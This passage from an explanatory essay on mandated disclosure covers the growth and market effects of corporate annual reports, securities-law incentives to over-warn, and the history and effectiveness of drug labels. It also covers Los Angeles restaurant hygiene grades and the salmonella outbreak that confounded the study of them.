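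Mandates look worse for very small companies. In 1999 regulators began requiring companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small companies' shares, to file with the SEC. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found that most companies that had not been filing left the service, while shares in those that stayed and complied became easier to trade. On balance the evidence favours mandatory disclosure for companies large enough to attract professional readers, though none of it shows how long the documents need to be.

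### Why annual reports doubled in length

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed almost 76,000 annual reports filed by 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median length grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The reports also became more repetitive, harder to read and less specific, with fewer numbers per word.

The researchers used a statistical method that groups words which tend to appear together into topics, and then estimates how much of each report belongs to each topic. They found 150 topics, and three of them accounted for virtually all of the growth:

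- fair value, which covers what the company's assets would sell for today
- internal controls, the company's procedures for catching accounting errors and fraud
- risk factors, a list of what could go wrong

Each topic grew sharply in the year when a new rule on it took effect. The growing complexity of business explained little of the trend, and so did the risk of lawsuits, which companies often give as a reason for long reports. Lawyers may still have influenced how companies responded to the new rules. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, the same researchers' CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, mentions complaints that company lawyers advise disclosing every related detail, important or not. Even companies to which a rule hardly applied added text, much of it boilerplate.

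By 2013, the median annual report had about 3,300 words that were repeated verbatim elsewhere in the report. By one readability formula, a reader needed 21.6 years of education to follow it, roughly enough for a doctorate. Such formulas count long words and long sentences, so they exaggerate the difficulty for analysts who see words like "amortization" every day.

In the earlier draft, only the risk factors seemed to give investors new information. Companies with more of this text had more trading and larger price movements around the filing date, and the text helped to predict how strongly their shares would later move with the market. The sections on fair value and internal controls showed none of these patterns. This is surprising because risk factors are the part of the report that critics most often dismiss as legal padding.

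### Changes that professional readers missed

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) found that stock prices often don't move when a filing contains bad news, though they should if professionals read filings carefully. Companies tend to reuse last year's report, so the researchers measured how much the wording of each report had changed, using the filings of all American public companies from 1995 to 2014.

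One of their examples is Baxter, a large maker of medical products. Its annual report of February 2010 mentioned recalls 50% more often than the previous one, and its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often. It also changed a warning of possible "additional charges" related to the pump to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react to the report. In late April *The New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles and were still down six months later.

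Cohen and colleagues then tested the idea on the whole market by calculating what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and selling short those that had changed them most. After adjustment for the usual measures of risk, the return was between 0.34% and 0.58% a month over the following year, or up to 7% annually. When they counted only changes to the risk factors, it rose to 1.88% a month, more than 22% a year. Large changes also tended to precede lower profits and even bankruptcies, which analysts following the companies had mostly failed to predict.

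On average, share prices did not move when the changed reports came out. They fell months later, when the news that the changes had hinted at became public. Investors seem to have compared numbers from year to year but not words, perhaps because financial tables show last year's figures beside this year's, but readers have to find the old report to compare the text.

*Got Information?*, an earlier study of filings from 1996 to 2001, did find unusually large price movements on the day of filing and just after it. The two results are compatible, because investors may react to a new profit figure that day but miss an altered sentence a hundred pages later. Older research that Cohen and colleagues cite suggests investors used to respond to changes in the text but did so less as reports grew longer, although that trend alone can't show that length was the cause.

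The 22% comes from the best of several strategies, and investors who try it now would probably earn less. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published ways of predicting share returns and found that the returns averaged 58% lower after publication. Even the lower figure of 7% casts doubt on the idea that experts protect everyone else, because many analysts followed these large companies. An ordinary investor who bought Baxter shares in March 2010 paid too much, even though the warning had been public for weeks.

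### Shorter and less frequent reports

The SEC has tried to help ordinary investors by giving them less to read. Since 2009, it has let mutual funds send buyers a Summary Prospectus instead of the full one. The summary is two to four pages long and covers the fund's aims, strategy, risks, costs and past performance, as NBER's *Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* explains.

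Beshears and colleagues tested summary prospectuses by asking people to choose one portfolio of share funds and one of bond funds. Some received full prospectuses and others received summaries. People with the summaries spent less time deciding but chose much the same funds. If their choices were no worse, the time saved is a small gain.

However, people chose poorly. Some of the funds charged a load, a sales fee that the fund takes out of the investment. Someone who pays a 5% load and sells a month later has to earn about 5% in that month to break even. Yet even people whose investments would last only one month did not avoid loads. Their choices would have made sense only if they expected their funds to beat the ones with the lowest loads by 24 percentage points a year. More likely, they overlooked the loads or didn't understand them. Prominent terms did help people choose between gift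 cards in Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler's experiment, but the fee there was one of very few things to consider.

Since late 2020, the SEC has required a company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages to keep the full text and add a summary of no more than two pages at the front of the report. The summary may help a newcomer, but a professional who wants to know what has changed since last year would get more from a comparison with the previous report.

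In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. It had required only semiannual reports from 1955 until 1970. Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026) explains that a company would choose each year by ticking a box on its annual report, and would then file one semiannual report in place of three quarterly ones. Companies that switched could still announce quarterly results in press releases, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, which adds that the SEC has asked whether the change would make companies harder to compare.

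British experience suggests that many companies would keep reporting quarterly if the requirement ended. The United Kingdom stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found that fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing them by the end of 2015.

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, also complained of "disclosure overload" at an accounting conference in December 2025. Sandy Peters, who heads financial reporting policy at CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, replied that the institute had already challenged this idea in 2013. The two may have different readers in mind. Added length does little harm to professionals who can search a report, but they may lose a lot if a section is removed.

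### Machine readers

Computers now do much of the reading. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to the NBER paper *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A program can compare this year's report with last year's in seconds, so it could in principle catch the changes that human investors missed at Baxter.

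Language models can also shorten the text. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 to summarise a large sample of documents from 2009 to 2020, made up of managers' discussions of company results in annual reports and transcripts of calls with analysts. The summaries averaged 25% of the original length for the written discussions and 30% for the calls.

The researchers then counted positive and negative words in the originals and in the summaries. The summaries had a stronger tone than the originals, whether positive or negative, and their tone better explained the market's reaction than the originals' tone did. GPT-3.5 was trained on text from the same years, so its summaries might in theory have reflected how the companies later fared, but the result also held for documents written after its training ended.

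A document's "bloat" is the share of it that disappears in the summary, so a discussion of 10,000 words that shrinks to 2,500 has a bloat of 75%. Companies' documents were more bloated when they were losing money, and companies with more bloated documents had share prices that reflected information less efficiently. Disney's most bloated earnings call came in November 2022, when its chief executive talked about the company's hundredth anniversary and a family visit to Disneyland while its streaming business was making heavy losses. The board dismissed him two weeks later. Managers may pad their reports to hide bad news, though a company in trouble may also have more to explain.

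Summaries of this kind capture a document's general message well, but they would be less reliable for detecting small changes in wording. At Baxter, part of the warning was the added word "substantial". A summary a quarter as long as the report could easily omit that word, and even if the word stayed in, someone who read only this year's summary would not know it was new.

Companies now adapt their filings to machine readers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. They found that companies whose filings attracted more machine downloads wrote reports that were easier for software to process, and that investors traded on those reports sooner. This adaptation is useful because it gets information from filings into prices faster.

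The same companies also changed their vocabulary. Researchers had long measured the tone of financial documents with a general Harvard dictionary, which counts words like "liability" as negative even when an accountant uses them neutrally. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and trading programs began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then reduced their use of the listed words relative to companies with few, but did not do the same for the words in the Harvard dictionary. The two groups had followed the same trend before 2011, so the list probably caused the difference. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, also attributes a fall in negative tone to BERT, a Google language model that became available in 2018.

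A company that replaces a negative word with a milder one makes the measure less useful, even if it hasn't lied. Better software may also lead companies to say less. Bertomeu argues in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* that when investors use AI models that sometimes invent facts, they trust what they read a little less, so companies gain less from volunteering information. The errors also make it harder to tell when a company has deliberately withheld information. The same problems could arise when AI models read system cards.

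### Warnings, omissions and lawsuits

Investors can sue a company over false statements in its filings and over some omissions. The rules are strictest for new issues. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one that the law required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, but its directors, its auditors and the banks that sell the issue can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. They therefore have a financial reason to check the prospectus before the public sees it.

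Investors who sue over annual and quarterly reports usually do so under the 1934 law's Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. They do not have to show that they read the report. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court reasoned that a false statement about an actively traded share distorts its price, so anyone who trades at that price can be presumed to have relied on the statement. The law thus protects investors who never read a filing, even though it binds shoppers to software licences they never opened. Gilson and Kraakman support the idea but criticise the test that courts apply. Courts ask whether the market for the share is efficient and treat the answer as a yes or no, but Gilson and Kraakman think they should ask whether the false statement affected the price.

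A company generally faces less legal risk for leaving a subject out of its reports than for describing it in a misleading way. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks, many of which held a high-sulphur fuel oil, and its filings did not discuss how an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel might affect that business. Its shares fell about 41% in 2018 after it revealed that customers were leaving. Investors sued, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that they could not use the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements to sue a company just for leaving information out, even if SEC rules required it. They can sue if the omission makes something else in the report misleading. The SEC can still take action over omissions, and investors can still sue under Section 11 over omissions from the documents for a new issue.

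In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields companies from investor lawsuits over some forecasts, because it worried that fear of being sued was stopping them from discussing their prospects. A company is protected if it labels a forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, it is still protected unless investors prove that it knew the forecast was false. Because either condition is enough, several appeals courts have held that good warnings protect even a forecast that the company didn't believe. The safe harbour does not cover audited financial statements or a company's first sale of shares to the public.

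Courts have refused to let companies warn that something might happen when it already has. In 1996 a federal judge in New York compared such a warning to telling a fellow hiker to watch out for a ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away. Investors made a similar accusation against Facebook, whose annual report for 2016 said that users' data could be misused. They said the company already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without ruling on it.

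Under these rules, omitting a warning can be very expensive for a company, while adding one costs little. Harvard Magazine (2019) describes the result as a strong incentive to include "even the tiniest details". Shareholders also mostly sue over omitted bad news, and rarely over omitted good news. Cohen and colleagues think this may partly explain why 86% of the changes they found in annual reports were negative in tone.

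Companies therefore have a clear legal reason to over-warn, which makes their reports tedious. But their lawyers also have a reason to strengthen a warning when the danger grows, because the old wording may no longer protect the company. This probably explains why changes in the risk factors predicted returns better than changes in the managers' own discussion, where companies have more freedom over what to write. Readers can still learn from text that a company includes to protect itself by comparing it with last year's version.

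### What auditors check

The law requires an independent accounting firm to audit a company's annual financial statements, so investors do not have to take them on trust. Auditors examine samples of transactions, ask banks to confirm how much money the company holds, and watch staff count the inventory in warehouses. They then give an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. Many companies wanted audits before any law required them. Benston found that outside accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, and 94% by 1934.

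The auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements and their notes and, at larger companies, the internal controls over financial reporting. Auditors read the managers' discussion and the risk factors for conflicts with the accounts, but do not verify these sections. Much of the text that grew longest has therefore been checked less than the numbers.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Enron, an energy company that hid its debts, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, the year before it collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a public board to inspect auditors' work. The act also made chief executives and chief financial officers personally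 certify their companies' reports.

The internal-control disclosures that made annual reports longer come from the 2002 law. According to Dyer and colleagues' earlier draft, they gave the market no new information when the reports came out. Investors may still have benefited, because a company has to test its controls before it can state that they work, and at a larger company the auditor tests them too. If a company finds a weakness during the year and repairs it in time, its annual report may read much like any other, even though its accounts have become more reliable.

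## Drug labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the whole text of a prescription drug's label before the drug goes on sale, whereas an auditor checks only part of a company's annual report. The label is a technical document, often dozens of pages long, that covers what the drug is for, how to give it, who should not take it and what harm it can do. It is written for doctors. Under regulations from 1938, labels were expected to use medical terms that ordinary people were unlikely to understand, as Schwartz and Woloshin recount in *The Drug Facts Box* (2013). Doctors mostly see only the parts of the label reprinted in reference works such as UpToDate.

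When the FDA thinks a drug has serious risks, it can require pharmacies to give patients a Medication Guide, a separate leaflet that the drug company writes and the FDA approves. Pharmacies hand out about 506 million of these guides a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Drug Warning Labels* (2026), a summary of an FDA notice.

### Writing for a regulator

Drug companies write their own labels, though many doctors and patients assume the FDA does. Since 1962 a company has had to show that its drug is safe and effective when used as the proposed label describes. FDA reviewers with medical and statistical training spend up to a year on the company's data, which usually include at least two large randomised trials, and the agency then approves the exact wording. A company that wanted to leave out a harm found in its trials would need approval from people who had read the results. Websites can post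 privacy policies, and AI developers can publish system cards, without anyone's approval.

Drug labels still omit important facts. The FDA approved Zometa at a dose of 4 mg to treat dangerously high blood calcium in cancer patients. The label warned that 8 mg damages the kidneys, but Schwartz and Woloshin found that it did not mention that the death rate in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. The FDA approved a stronger version of the dementia drug Aricept although its own medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against it, and the label did not mention their recommendation.

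Labels can be especially vague about how well a drug works. The label for Abilify, as an add-on treatment for depression, said only that it was "superior to placebo" on a rating scale. In the trials, patients who took it improved by an average of three points more on the 60-point scale than patients who took a placebo. FDA guidance suggests giving less detail when a trial's results are hard to translate into everyday practice, and gives depression scales as an example. Schwartz and Woloshin object that doctors cannot judge a drug without these figures. The figures are public, but they are in FDA review documents that typically run to hundreds of pages and have poor summaries.

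### Seventy side effects

Labels are much more thorough about harms. In 2011 Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan published a count of the side effects on 5,602 labels downloaded from a federal website in December 2009. They used a program that was 94% accurate at finding side effects in label text. Psychiatric News reports that the median label listed 49 different side effects and the average label about 70. The longest list had 525. The program found 534,125 mentions, about 95 per label, so roughly a quarter of them repeated an effect the same label had already named.

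The median list had 43 entries for drugs approved in the 1960s and 63 for those approved in the decade before the study, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy. The 200 most commonly dispensed drugs also had longer lists than the rest.

In Live Science's *Average Drug Label Lists Whopping 70 Side Effects*, Duke said that much of this text has more to do with protecting companies from lawsuits than with how toxic the drugs are. Suppose a company hears of two cases of hearing loss among half a million users and can't tell whether its drug was responsible. If leaving hearing loss off the label carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $7 million verdict, the omission costs the company $7,000 on average. Adding two words to the list costs it almost nothing, but gives doctors one more item to read past.

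Warnings are also easier to add than to remove, because the FDA lets a company add or strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterwards, but generally requires approval before the company removes one. In a discussion of drug interactions published by the National Academies, Judy Staffa of the FDA described the fear of liability for leaving out an interaction, even a theoretical one.

Duke's count cannot show how much of the length comes from the fear of being sued. Newer drugs have often gone through larger trials, and companies record any health problem patients have during a trial, including headaches they would have had anyway. A popular drug also has more users who can report problems. New and popular drugs would therefore probably have longer lists even if no company worried about lawsuits.

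Drug labels group risks by seriousness, which makes the long lists less harmful. The gravest risks go in a boxed warning at the top, other serious ones in a section called Warnings and Precautions, and the rest under Adverse Reactions, as Wu, Ingle and colleagues explain in *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (2019). A doctor can read the first two sections and skip most of the third. The Medication Guide for Abilify helped patients less because it put akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, in the same list as headaches and nausea, although 25% of patients on the drug had it in the trials, compared with 4% on placebo.

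### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which nearly all American states follow, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. Courts reason that patients cannot get a prescription drug without a doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient and can judge whether the drug is suitable. This reasoning is weaker where no doctor makes an individual decision, so some courts have made an exception for mass vaccination. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court made another exception for drugs that companies advertise directly to the public.

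The doctrine assumes that doctors read the warnings, but a company may be safer from liability if they don't. After a man taking the antidepressant Zoloft killed himself, his widow sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, for failing to warn of the risk of suicide. The prescribing doctor said he had not read Pfizer's warnings. Federal courts in California, including an appeals court in 2004, ruled for Pfizer on the ground that a stronger warning would have made no difference to a doctor who didn't read it.

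A manufacturer may still have to pay for an inadequate warning to doctors, even if the FDA approved the warning. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont in April 2000 with a migraine and received Phenergan, a drug for nausea. Phenergan causes gangrene if it gets into an artery. A physician assistant used "IV push", injecting the drug directly into what was supposed to be a vein, and some of it reached an artery. Levine lost her right hand and then her forearm. A drip would have been much safer, because the saline does not flow properly unless the needle is in a vein.

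The label did warn of gangrene and amputation. A long paragraph on accidental injection into an artery described injecting irritant drugs through the tube of a working drip as "usually preferable." But the label contained no specific warning about IV push, and a jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for her earlier settlement with the clinic. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that the FDA had approved the label and that a state jury could not overrule it. The federal government sided with Wyeth in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*.

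The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The majority held that the company is responsible for its label at all times, and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. Wyeth would have had a defence if it had shown clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change, but it showed no such evidence.

The history of the Phenergan label suggests that a regulator can approve a label without closely reviewing every sentence in it. Wyeth applied for a revised label in 1981. In 1987 the FDA suggested different wording about injection into arteries. Wyeth submitted a version in 1988 and got no answer until 1996, when the FDA told it to keep the old text. The FDA approved the application in 1998. The trial court found no evidence that either Wyeth or the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice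 between IV push and a drip. By then, at least 20 people had lost limbs in similar accidents since the 1960s.

Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, doubted that a stronger warning would have helped Levine. The assistant had given more than the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain, although the label said to stop. The jury had heard this evidence and decided that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Alito's doubt is reasonable, since the assistant seems to have missed or ignored warnings already on the label. Still, a plain instruction to use a drip would have been easier to follow than a paragraph about how to avoid arteries.

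In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not sue makers of generic drugs over inadequate warnings, because generics must copy the brand-name label and their makers cannot strengthen it on their own. Generics make up about nine in ten American prescriptions. In 2019 the Court explained that a brand-name company can defend itself by showing that it gave the FDA all the relevant information about a risk and that the agency refused the warning. This gives the company another reason to propose warnings, since a proposal either puts the risk on the label or, if the FDA refuses, gives the company a defence.

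Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order label changes, not just request them. In November 2026 it required new safety information about a rare eye condition on the labels of GLP-1 drugs, which include the weight-loss drug Wegovy (FDA, 2026).

### Highlights

In 2006 the FDA redesigned the drug label written for doctors. According to the National Academies, the FDA had estimated that confusing medical information led to 300,000 preventable injuries a year. The Physician Labeling Rule put a summary of about half a page, called Highlights, above the full text. Highlights lists the drug's uses and doses, any boxed warning, the other main warnings and the most common side effects, and refers the reader to numbered sections of the full text for details.

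Highlights also lists recent major changes with their dates, and lines in the margin of the full text mark the new passages. The investors who overlooked Baxter's stronger warning about its infusion pumps in 2010 had no such list or markings to point them to it.

The rule did not make the label shorter. The FDA had wanted to discourage companies from listing every reported side effect "no matter how infrequent or minor", but Duke and his colleagues found that labels in the new format listed more side effects than those in the old one. Part of the difference may come from the age of the drugs, since the rule applied mainly to newer ones. A doctor who needs only the half page may not care how long the rest is. Whether the half page helps doctors prescribe better is a separate question. In a commentary on Duke's study, the pharmacists Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo called for tests of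 how well labels work, including whether health professionals understand them.

### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin, with Gilbert Welch, designed the drug facts box, a one-page summary table that patients could use too. It shows what percentage of people had each outcome with and without the drug. The box for Abilify, for example, shows that an extra 11% of patients had a clinically important improvement in their depression, and an extra 21% had akathisia (restlessness and an urge to move).

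The FDA doubted that consumers would understand such a table. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2007) showed 274 people a table for tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. On average, the participants answered four out of five questions about the data correctly.

In 2009 the three researchers published two randomised trials, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. Everyone saw advertisements for two drugs with invented names and real data. Some people also got facts boxes, and the others got the small print that normally goes with a drug advertisement. One trial compared two heartburn drugs, and "Maxtor" was clearly the better one. The other covered two heart drugs, including "Concor", a cholesterol-lowering statin. The trials had 231 and 219 participants, all adults aged 35 to 70, who answered by mail, according to The Doctor Will See You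 Now.

| What people got right | With facts boxes | With the usual small print |
|---|---|---|
| Maxtor is "a lot more effective" than the other heartburn drug | 70% | 8% |
| Which heartburn drug they should choose | 68% | 31% |
| How much Concor lowers the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

In the group without boxes, 65% overestimated Concor's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These differences are much larger than any Ben-Shahar and Chilton found when they simplified a privacy notice. One reason is that the usual small print gave no figures for benefits, so people without a box had to guess two of the three answers. The trials therefore tested new information as well as a better layout. Participants could look at the box while they answered, and they were choosing between imaginary prescriptions, so the results do not show that patients would end up on better drugs. Schwartz and Woloshin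 also had a financial interest as co-founders and shareholders of Informulary, which provides drug information.

In 2011 they published a larger trial, with 2,944 people, which tested whether a short explanation helped people interpret the box. Some participants were told that lower cholesterol does not necessarily mean fewer heart attacks. Of these, 71% chose a drug that had prevented heart attacks over one that had only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of the others. A similar explanation about the unknown risks of new drugs raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%.

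Writing the single-page box takes a lot of reading, because the writer has to take the figures from the FDA's long review documents and decide which trials and outcomes to include. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook for this and tested it with seven FDA reviewers, hoping the agency would one day write the boxes itself. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended the box, and the 2010 health care law required the agency to consider it. The FDA replied that it needed another three to five years to decide, and it has never made the box mandatory.

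### The one-page leaflet

The FDA has instead spent decades trying to introduce a standard leaflet for patients. It proposed mandatory leaflets in 1980, but the incoming Reagan administration withdrew the rule. In 2023, the FDA's *Medication Guides* proposed a one-page document in a standard format, called Patient Medication Information. Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule* counts this current proposal as the third attempt. Companies would write a page for each prescription drug that patients use outside hospital and submit it to the FDA. It would cover the drug's use, important safety information, common side effects and directions. Unlike the facts box, it would not have to include how well the drug works.

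In September 2025 the government's regulatory agenda still listed the leaflet rule among the FDA's long-term actions. A new agenda moved it to the final rule stage on 14 August 2026, according to Craven's *This Week at FDA* (2026). Agencies often miss the dates in these agendas, sometimes by years, according to Eglovitch's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (2026). By early December 2026 the FDA had not issued the final rule.

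The FDA also plans to make some drug information longer. Television advertisements can currently mention the major risks and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. A rule that the agency expected to propose in December 2026 would require them to include all the side effects listed on the label.

### Whether boxed warnings change prescribing

Doctors sometimes barely respond even to the boxed warning, the shortest and most prominent part of a drug label. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people with certain illnesses or taking certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors across the country. Walter Smalley and colleagues compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after these warnings. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at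 one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third. The manufacturer stopped marketing the drug in the United States in 2000.

Doctors responded more to a 2005 warning about newer antipsychotics, which many prescribed to calm elderly people with dementia. In trials, about 4.5% of such patients taking the drugs died within ten weeks, compared with 2.6% of those taking a placebo. Ray Dorsey and colleagues found that use of these drugs in people with dementia had been rising by 16% a year, then fell by 19% in the year after the warning. Doctors could act on this warning by not prescribing the drugs, whereas the cisapride warning required them to check each patient's illnesses and other medicines.

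In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk warnings, including boxed warnings. Some warnings had large and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. When the FDA recommended closer monitoring, doctors mostly prescribed less of the drug and increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to others as well.

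The FDA sometimes removes boxed warnings. In October 2026 it removed statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxes on three menopause patches, EconoTimes reports in *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The government says production of such patches has doubled in a year. Health officials had also been publicly promoting hormone treatment, so the label changes may not be the main cause of the increase.

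The most disputed case is the warning on antidepressants for young people. In 2004 the FDA combined data from 24 trials with about 4,400 children and teenagers, and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The agency ordered a boxed warning that October and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to weigh the risk against the benefit and watch patients closely when they started the drugs, but did not tell doctors to stop prescribing them.

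In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Christine Lu and colleagues used the records of 11 health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with a projection of the earlier trend. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above the projection among adolescents (two extra per 100,000) and 34% above it among young adults (four extra per 100,000). Suicides did not change. Lu and colleagues suggested that the warnings and the alarming news coverage had left some depressed young people without treatment.

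Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller replied in the same journal that suicide attempts probably had not risen. The study counted poisonings because the health plans often did not record whether an injury was deliberate. But many people who attempt suicide use other methods or other drugs, such as common painkillers, and some poisonings are accidents. National surveys and hospital data showed no similar rise in attempts among young people.

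The critics are more convincing about suicide attempts because their data measure attempts more directly. In a 2024 review, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues again concluded that the warnings had done harm, reporting less treatment and more suicide deaths. Soumerai had worked with Lu on the 2014 study, so the review is not an independent check. Studies of suicide deaths also have to separate the effects of the warnings from those of other changes in young people's lives during those years.

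The fall in prescriptions is much better established. The FDA had asked for closer supervision of patients, not fewer prescriptions, but Elaine Morrato and colleagues found that doctors saw young patients starting antidepressants no more often after the warning than before it.

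## Restaurant grades, toxic-release reports and food labels

The evidence that restaurant grades, toxic-release reports and food labels work is weaker than their reputations suggest. It is weakest for the best-known claim about restaurant grades, that they reduced food poisoning. A grade is one letter on a card in the window, much shorter than the boxed warning on a drug label, and supporters of disclosure often cite it as proof that disclosure works. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil rated restaurant grades one of only two highly effective systems among those they assessed. Even Ben-Shahar, who thinks mandated disclosure has mostly failed, once treated the grades as an exception. Toxic-release reports and food labels have similar reputations.

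### From an inspection to a letter

When Los Angeles County introduced its grades in 1998, an inspector started from 100 points and took off a fixed number for each violation, such as 5 for food at an unsafe temperature, 3 for signs of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with only these three problems scored 90, which was just enough for an A. Scores in the 80s earned a B and scores in the 70s a C. Below 70, the card showed the score itself. The county closed restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row.

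The county had inspected restaurants for years, but diners had no easy way to see the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them in January. Each city in the county decided whether restaurants had to display them. Inspectors came about twice a year, so a bad grade could stay in the window for months. Owners could pay $161 for one extra inspection a year.

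The US Public Health Service proposed letter grades for restaurants in 1940, and about 400 American cities had them by 1951 (Ho 2012, *Fudging the Nudge*). The FDA dropped them from its model food code in 1976. Its officials acknowledged that publishing results could push restaurants to improve, but they worried that a good grade would give diners false confidence, because a kitchen might be much dirtier a week after its inspection.

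### The Los Angeles study

Today's enthusiasm for grades rests largely on Jin and Leslie's 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. The paper uses the results of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its inspection score. Where cities made posting compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B.

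The average inspection score also rose, from about 75 to about 90, but the county had changed its scoring rules twice, and Jin and Leslie attributed only 4.4 points of the rise to compulsory cards. Some of those points may have come from inspectors scoring more leniently. After the cards were introduced, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. An inspector who had counted 11 points of violations could overlook one point and save the owner thousands of dollars in lost sales.

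Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test whether kitchens had really become cleaner. In Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness fell from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998 (13.3%), while in the rest of California they rose by 3.2%. Admissions for other digestive illnesses, which cleaner restaurants should not affect, rose slightly in Los Angeles. Combining these comparisons in one statistical model, they estimated that compulsory cards had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

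Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and his colleagues had planned to use the same measure, foodborne hospital admissions, in a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They calculated that admissions were too few and too erratic for the trial to detect even a 20% effect, and wondered why an effect of that size had shown up so clearly in Los Angeles. So they collected hospital data going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964.

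The longer records showed that southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before the grades. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell for years, while egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the peak. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

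Neighbouring Orange County had the outbreak but never introduced grades. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

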